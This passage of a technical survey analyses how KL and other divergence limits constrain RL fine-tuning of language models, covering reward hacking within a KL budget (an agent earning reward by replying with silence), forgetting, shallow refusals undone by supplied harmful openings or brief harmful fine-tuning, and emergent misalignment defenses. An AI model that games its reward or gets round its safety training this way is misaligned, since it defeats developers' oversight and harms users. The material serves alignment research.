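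Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must end in such a policy. Under a fixed KL penalty, they think it more likely that reward and KL both keep growing. They worry more about a cap on KL, because an agent that already exploits an error in the reward can often make the exploit more extreme without increasing KL, and can then sacrifice ordinary quality to exploit the error further.

A bounded reward, such as a program's mark of 0 or 1, rules out the heavy-tailed case. Clipping other rewards to a fixed range does the same but can introduce new errors. A stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

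### An imitator in place of a trusted policy

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that optimizing a bounded reward can still go wrong within a KL limit. It bears on their argument, described earlier, that a policy can stay close to an imitator of people without staying close to people. In their theorem, switching to near-maximal reward after an unprecedented event adds at most about 0.7Δ nats to the total KL divergence from the imitator, where Δ is the extra length in bits of a program that makes the switch.

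Δ is the total length of four pieces of code, which describe the reward, the event, a number that encodes both the target performance and the probability of the history so far, and a fixed procedure for searching through policies. None of them grows with the number of actions still to come. If they add up to 1,000 bits, the switch uses at most about 690 nats of KL divergence. An average limit of 0.001 nats per action allows an agent 1,000 nats over a million actions, and it doesn't prevent the agent from using most of them at once.

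In the experiment, an agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the open language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's. The reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the sentiment of the student's replies. The agent's base policy was also Mixtral, and the agent's network enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then usually gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. Most of the KL divergence came from the agent's first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so further empty replies added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget switching to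 silence and succeeded only part of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of cases, the base model over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%, and the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. More optimization within a larger KL limit therefore made the teacher worse, at least as judged by a fairly weak model.

A KL limit of 10 nats allows a policy to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 comparable human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, a distance they didn't measure.

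Longer episodes with the same total budget didn't help, although they lowered the KL per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL instead of KL per token.

The experiment supports one part of Cohen and colleagues' argument, that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the theorem itself, because the larger KL limit corresponds to 29 bits, far too few to encode a search through policies, and because silence was a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The results also cover only six runs, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

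The proposed alternative, the pessimistic base described earlier, keeps a policy close to how people act as long as the true model of people is among those it treats as plausible. This takes human time, because the base sometimes asks a person for help. The probability of asking goes to zero, and the sum of its cubes over all time steps is finite. But the probability can still fall slowly, for example to about 1% after a million actions, and the total number of requests could grow without limit. Staying close to how people act would also stop the agent from using strategies that no person would think of, including good ones.

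### Divergences that cap more kinds of reward

A total variation (TV) limit does worse than a KL limit, as Cohen and colleagues proved, because the optimizer can put all the probability it moves on the highest-scoring actions. Within a TV of 0.01, an agent can take those actions 1% of the time, even if the base policy almost never takes them. If the reward has no upper limit, the average reward can therefore grow without limit, whether or not the reward's tails are heavy.

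Stricter divergences cap the average for a wider range of rewards:

| Limited quantity | Sufficient condition on the old policy's rewards | Resulting cap |
|---|---|---|
| TV | bounded range | rise of at most TV × range |
| New-weighted KL | light tails | rise of at most σ√(2K) if normal |
| Chi-squared | finite variance | rise of at most σ√χ² |
| Max-divergence | finite average, no negative rewards | at most e^D times the old average |

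The chi-squared cap follows from the covariance argument used earlier for rare behaviors, with the reward in place of the indicator. In the heavy-tailed example, the reward's standard deviation is 0.87, so a chi-squared limit of 0.04 lets the average reward rise by at most 0.17. The policies in that example raised the average reward by 15 and had chi-squared divergences of a million or more.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, generalize this with the Rényi divergences, a family that runs from KL at order 1 through ln(1 + χ²) at order 2 to max-divergence at infinite order. They describe tails by a number θ, such that the probability of a reward more than x from its average falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/C)^θ), up to a factor of 2. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. For any order above 1, the rise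 in average reward is at most

$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,(D + k)^{1/\theta} + 2\Big)$$

where D is the Rényi divergence and k is a constant that depends on the order and θ. A fixed limit on D therefore rules out unlimited rewards. It doesn't show that a small divergence has a small effect. With θ = ½ and order 2, the formula allows a rise of more than 8C even when D is zero and the policies are identical. The chi-squared cap is much tighter for small updates, and it also covers power-law tails like those in the example, which are too heavy for any θ. For best-of-n selection, Zhang and colleagues show that the average reward grows at most like (ln n)^{1/θ}, so heavy tails speed up its growth but can't make it infinite for a given n.

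In one experiment, researchers made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to powers of up to 10, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and leveled off. The researchers saw a similar contrast when a model searched for token sequences that its reward model overrated. But they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and a higher order never gives a smaller penalty for the same policy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a larger penalty rather than from the type of divergence.

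Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give another reason to prefer chi-squared divergence to KL. If a reward model's root-mean-square error is e on the old policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most e√(1 + χ²). With a chi-squared divergence of 3, for example, the average error is at most 2e. A small KL doesn't guarantee a similar bound, because the new policy can still be much more likely than the old one to produce the responses where the reward model is most wrong.

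Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that, at the KL-regularized optimum, a response's reward equals β ln ρ plus a constant, where ρ is its probability ratio to the reference. The new method replaces ln ρ with ρ + ln ρ and clips extreme values. For large ratios, the ρ term dominates, so ρ grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

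The difference is large for rare behaviors. Suppose a one-in-a-million behavior is worth 1 extra point:

| β | Ideal probability with ln ρ | Ideal probability with ρ + ln ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 0.0096% |

They prove that the amount of preference data needed to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. For DPO and standard RLHF, the amount depends on whichever policy in the class the data covers worst, so errors on responses that hardly appear in the data can mislead the optimizer. As with any limit on probability ratios, rare but excellent responses gain probability just as slowly as harmful ones.

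### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

When a policy gives a single response to a prompt, limiting the divergence between responses covers everything the policy does, but an agent that acts many times also changes its own situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy chooses insulin doses and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

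They therefore limit the divergence between occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. A chi-squared limit on this divergence directly limits how often any behavior can occur. If χ² is at most 0.04, a behavior that takes up a millionth of the base policy's time can take up at most about 0.02% of the new policy's. This limit doesn't depend on the effective horizon, unlike the earlier limit of D/(1−γ) based on the average TV between action distributions.

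Their main theorem concerns a proxy that has a correlation c with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

In the proof, the standardized proxy equals c times the standardized true reward plus √(1−c²) times an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The chi-squared cap lets the error's average rise by at most √χ², and subtracting the error's largest possible contribution gives the bound.

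Suppose the correlation c between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, the χ² divergence is 0.04 and the proxy rises by 0.15 standard deviations. The true reward must then rise by at least 0.07 standard deviations. At c = 0.5, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any rise in the true reward, because error alone could raise the proxy by 0.17. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like this. Their own bound requires an estimate of the correlation, which is hard to get when nobody can write down the true reward.

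They compared penalties in several simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for glucose and traffic, and higher is better:

| Training | Glucose | Pandemic policy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Proxy, action KL | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Proxy, state-action KL | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
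| Proxy, state-action chi-squared | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the glucose task, the action-level KL penalty prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the base policy. The occupancy penalties achieved most of the improvement possible with the true reward. Nearly all of the difference came from penalizing occupancy rather than from the choice of divergence, since KL did almost as well as chi-squared when both applied to states and actions. In the traffic task, the action-level penalty already worked fairly well. In the pandemic task, every penalty left the policy far below what training on the true reward achieved.

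These results show each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they could measure the true reward in their simulators. A developer without the true reward would have to guess the strength, but the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the action-level ones.

For a chatbot that writes one response, the occupancy measure is the distribution of prompts and responses, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. In that setting, training with a chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base model. The choice between the two kinds of penalty matters more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because the model's actions affect its later inputs.

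Occupancy measures are also harder to compute than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, then estimate the probability ratio from its output. That network learns from sampled behavior, so it can easily miss a state that the new policy reaches once in a million steps, even though chi-squared would penalize that state heavily if the ratio were known.

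## Whether measured divergence predicts forgetting and changed answers

A training run can cause serious harm even when the divergence is small, but most do not. How much behavior usually changes at a given divergence has to be measured, and researchers have done this mainly by studying forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before it learned a new task.

### KL on the new task as a predictor

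In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model something new. In reinforcement learning, the model learned from its own answers, which a program marked right or wrong. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned to reproduce answers from another source, usually another model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered abilities such as general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

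In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on old tasks stayed nearly the same, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities. They concluded that the KL divergence from the base model, weighted by the base model's probabilities and measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets under either method.

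Most of the evidence for this comes from a much smaller task, ParityMNIST, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a 4. The researchers first trained a small network on this task and on recognizing clothing in FashionMNIST images, with 500 images of each. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. They had about 500 runs for each of five methods, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

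ParityMNIST has many perfect solutions at different distances from the base network. One supervised version taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and another used two labels for each parity. If the base network splits its probability evenly over the five correct labels, these solutions have new-weighted KLs of about 1.6 and 0.9 nats. Reinforcement learning rewards all five correct labels equally, so the reward doesn't favor changing the split.

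Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Predictor | R² on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Old-weighted KL | 0.96 |
| New-weighted KL | 0.93 |
| TV | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

A further experiment is more persuasive than the fit. Its training labels came from the base network's own distribution with the wrong labels removed, which gives the perfectly accurate solution closest to the base. The network forgot even less after SFT on these labels than after reinforcement learning, so the supervised method itself doesn't cause the forgetting. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of KL, because labels that match what the network already does also require less change of every other kind.

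For the language models, R² was 0.71. Lambert's lecture quotes 0.96 for forgetting in general, without mentioning that it comes from the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates and point out that the errors average to zero. But this is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so other causes of forgetting could explain the weaker fit equally well.

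### Weaker and conflicting results

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but KL predicted forgetting less well. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. One kind of SFT used a larger model's answers, and the other, self-SFT, used the initial model's own correct answers. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between old-weighted KL and forgetting was 0.52. These are some of the exceptions among the 18 runs:

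| Run | Old-weighted KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU, self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval, self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU, self-SFT | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU, SFT | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval, SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown, reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

For every task, on both Qwen and Llama, reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the smallest drop. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons. Among the 12 supervised runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting falls to 0.37. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT, and anything else that differs between them would correlate with forgetting too. However, the KL values for SFT on Countdown are in the hundreds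 and dominate a straight-line fit. With the logarithm of KL, the correlation over all 18 runs rises to 0.62.

The values are so large that they presumably measure divergence over whole responses. Pinsker's inequality sets no limit on behavior change above 2 nats, so no bound explains why the last model in the table kept its abilities. The KL penalty doesn't explain it either, because removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to training on the model's own current outputs. SFT caused much less forgetting when they regenerated its data from the current model at the start of each pass.

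A third test comes from Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught models new facts from documents and developed a method that trains a model to predict a sentence without the preceding text as well as the original model could with it. They also checked whether KL per token on the training documents predicted losses in instruction following and mathematics. Each correlation covers six trained versions of one model:

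| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 8B | biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 7B | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. None of the eight correlations, negative or positive, is that large, so they neither refute nor support Shenfeld and colleagues. Even with 18 runs, Chen and colleagues' correlation has a 95% interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.79, if the runs are treated as independent.

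Padmanabhan and colleagues' results for single models raise a more serious objection. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news documents, the Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, while its score on another reasoning benchmark rose from 39.8% to 40.7%. A model has only one average KL on its training documents, so that number can't explain the difference. The abilities that declined most were usually those that had improved most in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation between that improvement and the later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98 across models. Refusals also come largely from post-training, which is a reason to examine them separately.

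Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite a larger KL. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that KL was associated with forgetting under evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favor those that score well. KL was not associated with forgetting under GRPO, but GRPO moved the model several orders of magnitude less, so there was little forgetting to predict.

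A few broken models can produce a strong correlation, so it matters which runs are included. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most of the 48 fine-tuning settings gave a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3. Including the collapsed models would make KL look like a good predictor even if it predicted little below 0.3. Even so, some researchers use average KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting, as in *GFT* (2026).

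### The direction of KL and the choice of prompts

Old-weighted KL predicts forgetting slightly better than new-weighted KL, which makes sense because old-weighted KL becomes large when a model stops giving answers it used to give. But it barely increases when the model starts doing something new, so a developer who monitors it because it predicts forgetting could miss the change that matters most for safety.

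Shenfeld and colleagues' theory concerns the other direction, the new-weighted KL. They prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest new-weighted KL from the starting point. If the base model sometimes makes mistakes, its old-weighted KL to every always-correct policy is infinite. Suppose the base model is wrong 10% of the time, and training lowers this to one in a million without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers. The new-weighted KL is then about 0.11 nats and has almost stopped growing, while the old-weighted KL is 1.06 nats and still rising. The old-weighted KL, which is the better predictor, therefore partly measures how thoroughly a model has stopped making mistakes.

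Papers on forgetting also discuss a separate matter, the direction of the KL divergence between the model and its training target. SFT minimizes a KL averaged over the target's outputs, while KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes one averaged over the model's own. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move, SFT caused slightly less forgetting. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact, while SFT took probability from the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar model, the optimum for SFT on new data alone gives the old curve no weight.

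The choice of prompts is a bigger problem for any guarantee. The theorems limit changes only on the prompts over which the developer averages the divergence, whereas *RL's Razor* uses divergence on chemistry questions, for example, to predict accuracy in programming. This is convenient because nobody can list everything the model could already do. But a model could match its base exactly on every chemistry question, giving a KL of zero, and still fail at everything else. Any connection between divergence on one task and accuracy on another has to come from the parameters the tasks share, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism.

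A small KL on the old tasks themselves guarantees little forgetting on those tasks. If the KL between whole responses averages 0.005 nats over a benchmark's prompts, accuracy on that benchmark can't fall by more than 5 percentage points. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that limiting KL on text resembling the model's earlier training data prevented forgetting better than training on that text again.

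Experiments that vary a penalty are better evidence of cause than correlations. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a strong KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting but also prevented most of the new learning, while a coefficient of 0.001 reduced forgetting substantially without hurting performance on the new task. Padmanabhan and colleagues had less consistent results with a coefficient of 0.1. On the news documents, it reduced the drop in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score from 13.4 points to 1.1, but reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's drop only from 25.4 points to 22.3.

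### A few tokens account for most of the change

Reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions unevenly across tokens, which averages can hide. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO was less tightly constrained, with no KL penalty and a looser clipping rule. At each token of the trained models' responses, the paper measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions. This divergence averages the KL of each distribution from the midpoint between them and can't exceed 0.69 nats. It was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT changed many more positions. On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end.

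The researchers then swapped tokens between the models on problems from the 2024 AIME. One model wrote the response, but at positions where the two diverged strongly, the other chose the token. These are the numbers of tokens that actually changed before accuracy reached roughly the other model's level:

| Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
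| Base tokens into SimpleRL responses | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive. The base model's substitutes usually looked reasonable to a human reader but still led to errors in the solution. Two models can therefore agree at 95% of positions and differ threefold in accuracy.

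A per-token average hides this pattern and also depends on response length. Suppose two models differ by 0.5 nats at each of 38 positions in a 1,000-token response and agree everywhere else. The total divergence is 19 nats, an average of 0.019 nats per token. If the trained model then pads its responses to 2,000 tokens with no further divergence, the 38 differences and their total stay the same, but the average halves.

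Rare behavior can also change while the divergence stays near zero. When the toxic-gas assistant's probability of complying rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the Jensen–Shannon divergence at the deciding token is only 0.002 nats. In the main analysis it would be exactly zero, because the researchers kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, as the models did when generating. The researchers also found few changes when they used estimates of the full distributions, but even then a tenfold rise in a rare behavior would look like no change.

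The same analysis suggests that reinforcement learning rarely promotes very unlikely tokens. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. That token had a base probability below 1% in only about 5% of these cases for DAPO, and almost never for SimpleRL. Typical training on mathematics is very different from the worst case, in which all the divergence comes from a one-in-a-million output.

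This reassurance applies only to single tokens. If a behavior requires ten choices in a row, each with probability 0.2 under the base model and 0.9 after training, its probability rises from one in ten million to 35%, although none of the ten tokens was unlikely under the base model. Even 5% matters in a long response, since 200 strongly changed positions would include about ten promotions of unlikely tokens. The researchers suspect that these rare promotions matter for better reasoning, because they were more common in the stronger model.

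### From a correlation to a test of the bounds

A developer can infer little about the one model they are about to release from a correlation across training runs. In Chen and colleagues' 18 runs, forgetting had a standard deviation of 12.4 points, and a straight-line prediction from KL reduces the typical error only to 10.9 points. Even an R² of 0.71 leaves errors about half as large as the original spread. None of these runs was designed to destroy an old ability while keeping KL small. A flawed reward could favor that outcome, and the correlation found in ordinary runs might then disappear.

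Forgetting is also an average over questions, so it can hide changed answers, as in the compression experiments described earlier. A model that scores 60% before and after training could have switched up to 80% of its answers between right and wrong. Shenfeld, Chen, Padmanabhan and their colleagues report scores rather than the number of changed answers, so their results can't show how well KL predicts whether the answer to a particular question changes.

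Nearly all of these comparisons are between a base model and a finished one, while the trust-region theorems concern successive policies. Shenfeld and colleagues also examined single updates on ParityMNIST, and found that updates that changed KL more tended to point more in the direction that worsens clothing recognition. Single updates are closer to what the theorems cover, but this result is a correlation in a very small network.

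To test the bounds directly, researchers would have to measure divergence and behavior on the same prompts. They could draw 100 responses per prompt from each of two successive checkpoints and estimate the change in the probability of a correct answer or a refusal, with a standard error of at most 0.07. Summing exact token-level KLs along the same responses would estimate the whole-response KL in both directions. The event formula then gives the largest change that each prompt's KL allows. Since the formula is a theorem, the open question is how much of the allowed change occurs in ordinary training, and on which prompts the change comes close to the limit.

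*RL's Razor* does not explain why a small KL on the new task would go with a small KL elsewhere. Repeating the measurement on prompts unlike the training data would show whether it does. A harsher test would train a model to lose an old ability while holding its KL on the new task fixed. How much of the ability the model loses would show how far the correlation between that KL and forgetting can fail when training is designed to break it.

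## Small average divergence and changes in safety behavior

Assistants learn to refuse requests mainly in post-training. The first few words of a response often determine whether the assistant will comply, so a model can switch between refusing and complying even when the divergence averaged over hundreds of tokens is small.

### Refusals and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares how Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training respond to 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when its responses had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The base model could already finish a refusal, so safety training only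 had to supply the opening.

Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained and base models token by token along harmful answers to the same instructions. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. They called this shallow safety alignment.

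The KL between whole responses hardly distinguishes a shallow safeguard from a deep one. It averages over text that the model itself writes, and a safety-trained model almost never writes a harmful opening. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 responses, and further training lowers its chance of continuing such an opening from 95% to 5%. The new-weighted KL there is 2.65 nats, but this adds less than 0.003 nats to the KL of the whole response. A user who can write the opening, however, can put the model in that situation every time.

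Training has the same limitation. Qi and colleagues point out that the reward in RLHF depends on responses the model generates, so a model that always starts by refusing is almost never penalized for what it would do after a harmful start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that if the opening of a response largely determines the rest, the later predictions have small gradients, and the training signal concentrates on the tokens that begin the refusal.

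Removing a shallow safeguard takes little training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The first few tokens again changed most. For sampled responses, the event formula implies that such a rise needs a new-weighted KL of at least 3.3 nats on those prompts. Over 325 tokens, the length of one refusal they quote, that minimum averages 0.01 nats per token. If harmful requests make up 1% of the prompts in the developer's average, and the model's behavior on the other prompts doesn't change, the reported figure could be as low as 0.0001 nats per token. The minimum old-weighted KL for the same rise is 2.0 nats. This is less than the KL in any of the fine-tuning runs by Chen and colleagues listed earlier, one of which left the model's other abilities intact.

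### Token-level measurements from 2026

The difference is also uneven in later measurements, but it is not always concentrated in the same place. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small Qwen model with and without safety instructions in its prompt. On 500 harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two versions spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after the 30th. It was especially high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", even after allowing for their position.

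*EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a model and its safety teacher diverged. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these tokens and accounted for 48.3% of the KL divergence. The remaining divergence, more than half, was in wording and style. A limit on total divergence would not distinguish between the two.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", that a safety-trained model favored more than its base model did. Multiplying the odds of these tokens by about 150 during generation cut the rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Boosting these tokens is therefore enough to produce refusals, but most of the safe responses remained when the tokens were blocked. This suggests that safety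 doesn't depend strongly on them, although the paper concludes that it does. The analysis used differences in probability rather than a divergence.

Some training methods spread the difference deeper into the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before announcing a decision. The KL between this safety-trained model and its unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. However, both models diverged sharply from the base model at the first token and stayed apart from it throughout. Where the divergence appears thus depends on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison.

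*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely training had made each token of an unsafe response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average log-ratio was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum, or factors of about 27 and 8,000 per token. The staged model also resisted supplied openings better. Even ordinary training had a substantial effect well past the first few tokens, so the 2024 finding doesn't apply to every safety-trained model.

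### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become unsafe on prompts unlike those used to fine-tune it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, is a natural test for divergence penalties because the harm appears on prompts very different from the data on which a developer would normally compute the penalty.

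Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. One defense added a KL penalty toward the original model with a coefficient of 0.1, computed only on the fine-tuning examples. Another mixed in 5% extra data, made up of the original model's answers to ordinary prompts.

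They then counted misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. A good defense lowers the first number and leaves the second alone, since a company that sells fine-tuning wants customers' narrow tasks to succeed. Each cell gives both percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model, general questions first:

| Fine-tuning data | No defense | KL penalty on the fine-tuning data | Original model's answers added |
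|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.7 / 54.1 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.3 / 22.5 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.9 / 52.2 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 0.6 / 17.7 |

The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 90% to 92% on every dataset, and by 86% to 100% in the larger model. This doesn't follow from the theorems, so the penalty's effect must have spread to these questions through the parameters that the prompts share, as misalignment does when there is no penalty.

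A 90% reduction can still leave a large increase. The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions. After legal fine-tuning with the penalty, the rate was 2.2%, about 28 times as high. By the event formula, that rise requires a KL of only 0.05 nats on those questions. Kaczér and colleagues report misbehavior rates for each penalty coefficient but not the KL each model reached, so these results don't show how close the models came to that minimum.

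The penalty also reduced how much of the narrow behavior the smaller model learned, by between 31% and 62%. The effect on harmless tasks varied widely. In a synthetic algebra task that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalized model never got above 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalized model did no worse (44.6% against 41.6%). In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a coefficient of 1. Apart from the reinforcement learning results, most of these figures come from single runs.

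The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a small amount of further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread again. Constraining features inside the network has a similar weakness. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) stopped fine-tuning from strengthening a few internal features linked to misalignment. This reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but it re-emerged with longer fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

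### Which prompts the penalty covers

The last column of the table also shows the effect of a KL penalty, although Kaczér and colleagues don't describe it that way. Training a model to reproduce the original model's sampled answers to a set of prompts has, on average, the same gradient as penalizing the old-weighted KL on those prompts. The two defenses therefore apply related penalties, one on the fine-tuning data and the other on ordinary requests.

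Moving the penalty to ordinary requests preserved almost all of the narrow learning in the smaller model. Misaligned answers to general questions still fell by 75% to 98%, a larger reduction than with the first penalty on two datasets and a smaller one on the other two. In the larger model, the reduction ranged from 68% to 100%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two penalties differ in strength and possibly in direction. But it suggests that much of a KL penalty's interference with narrow learning comes from applying it to the prompts where the developer wants the model to change.

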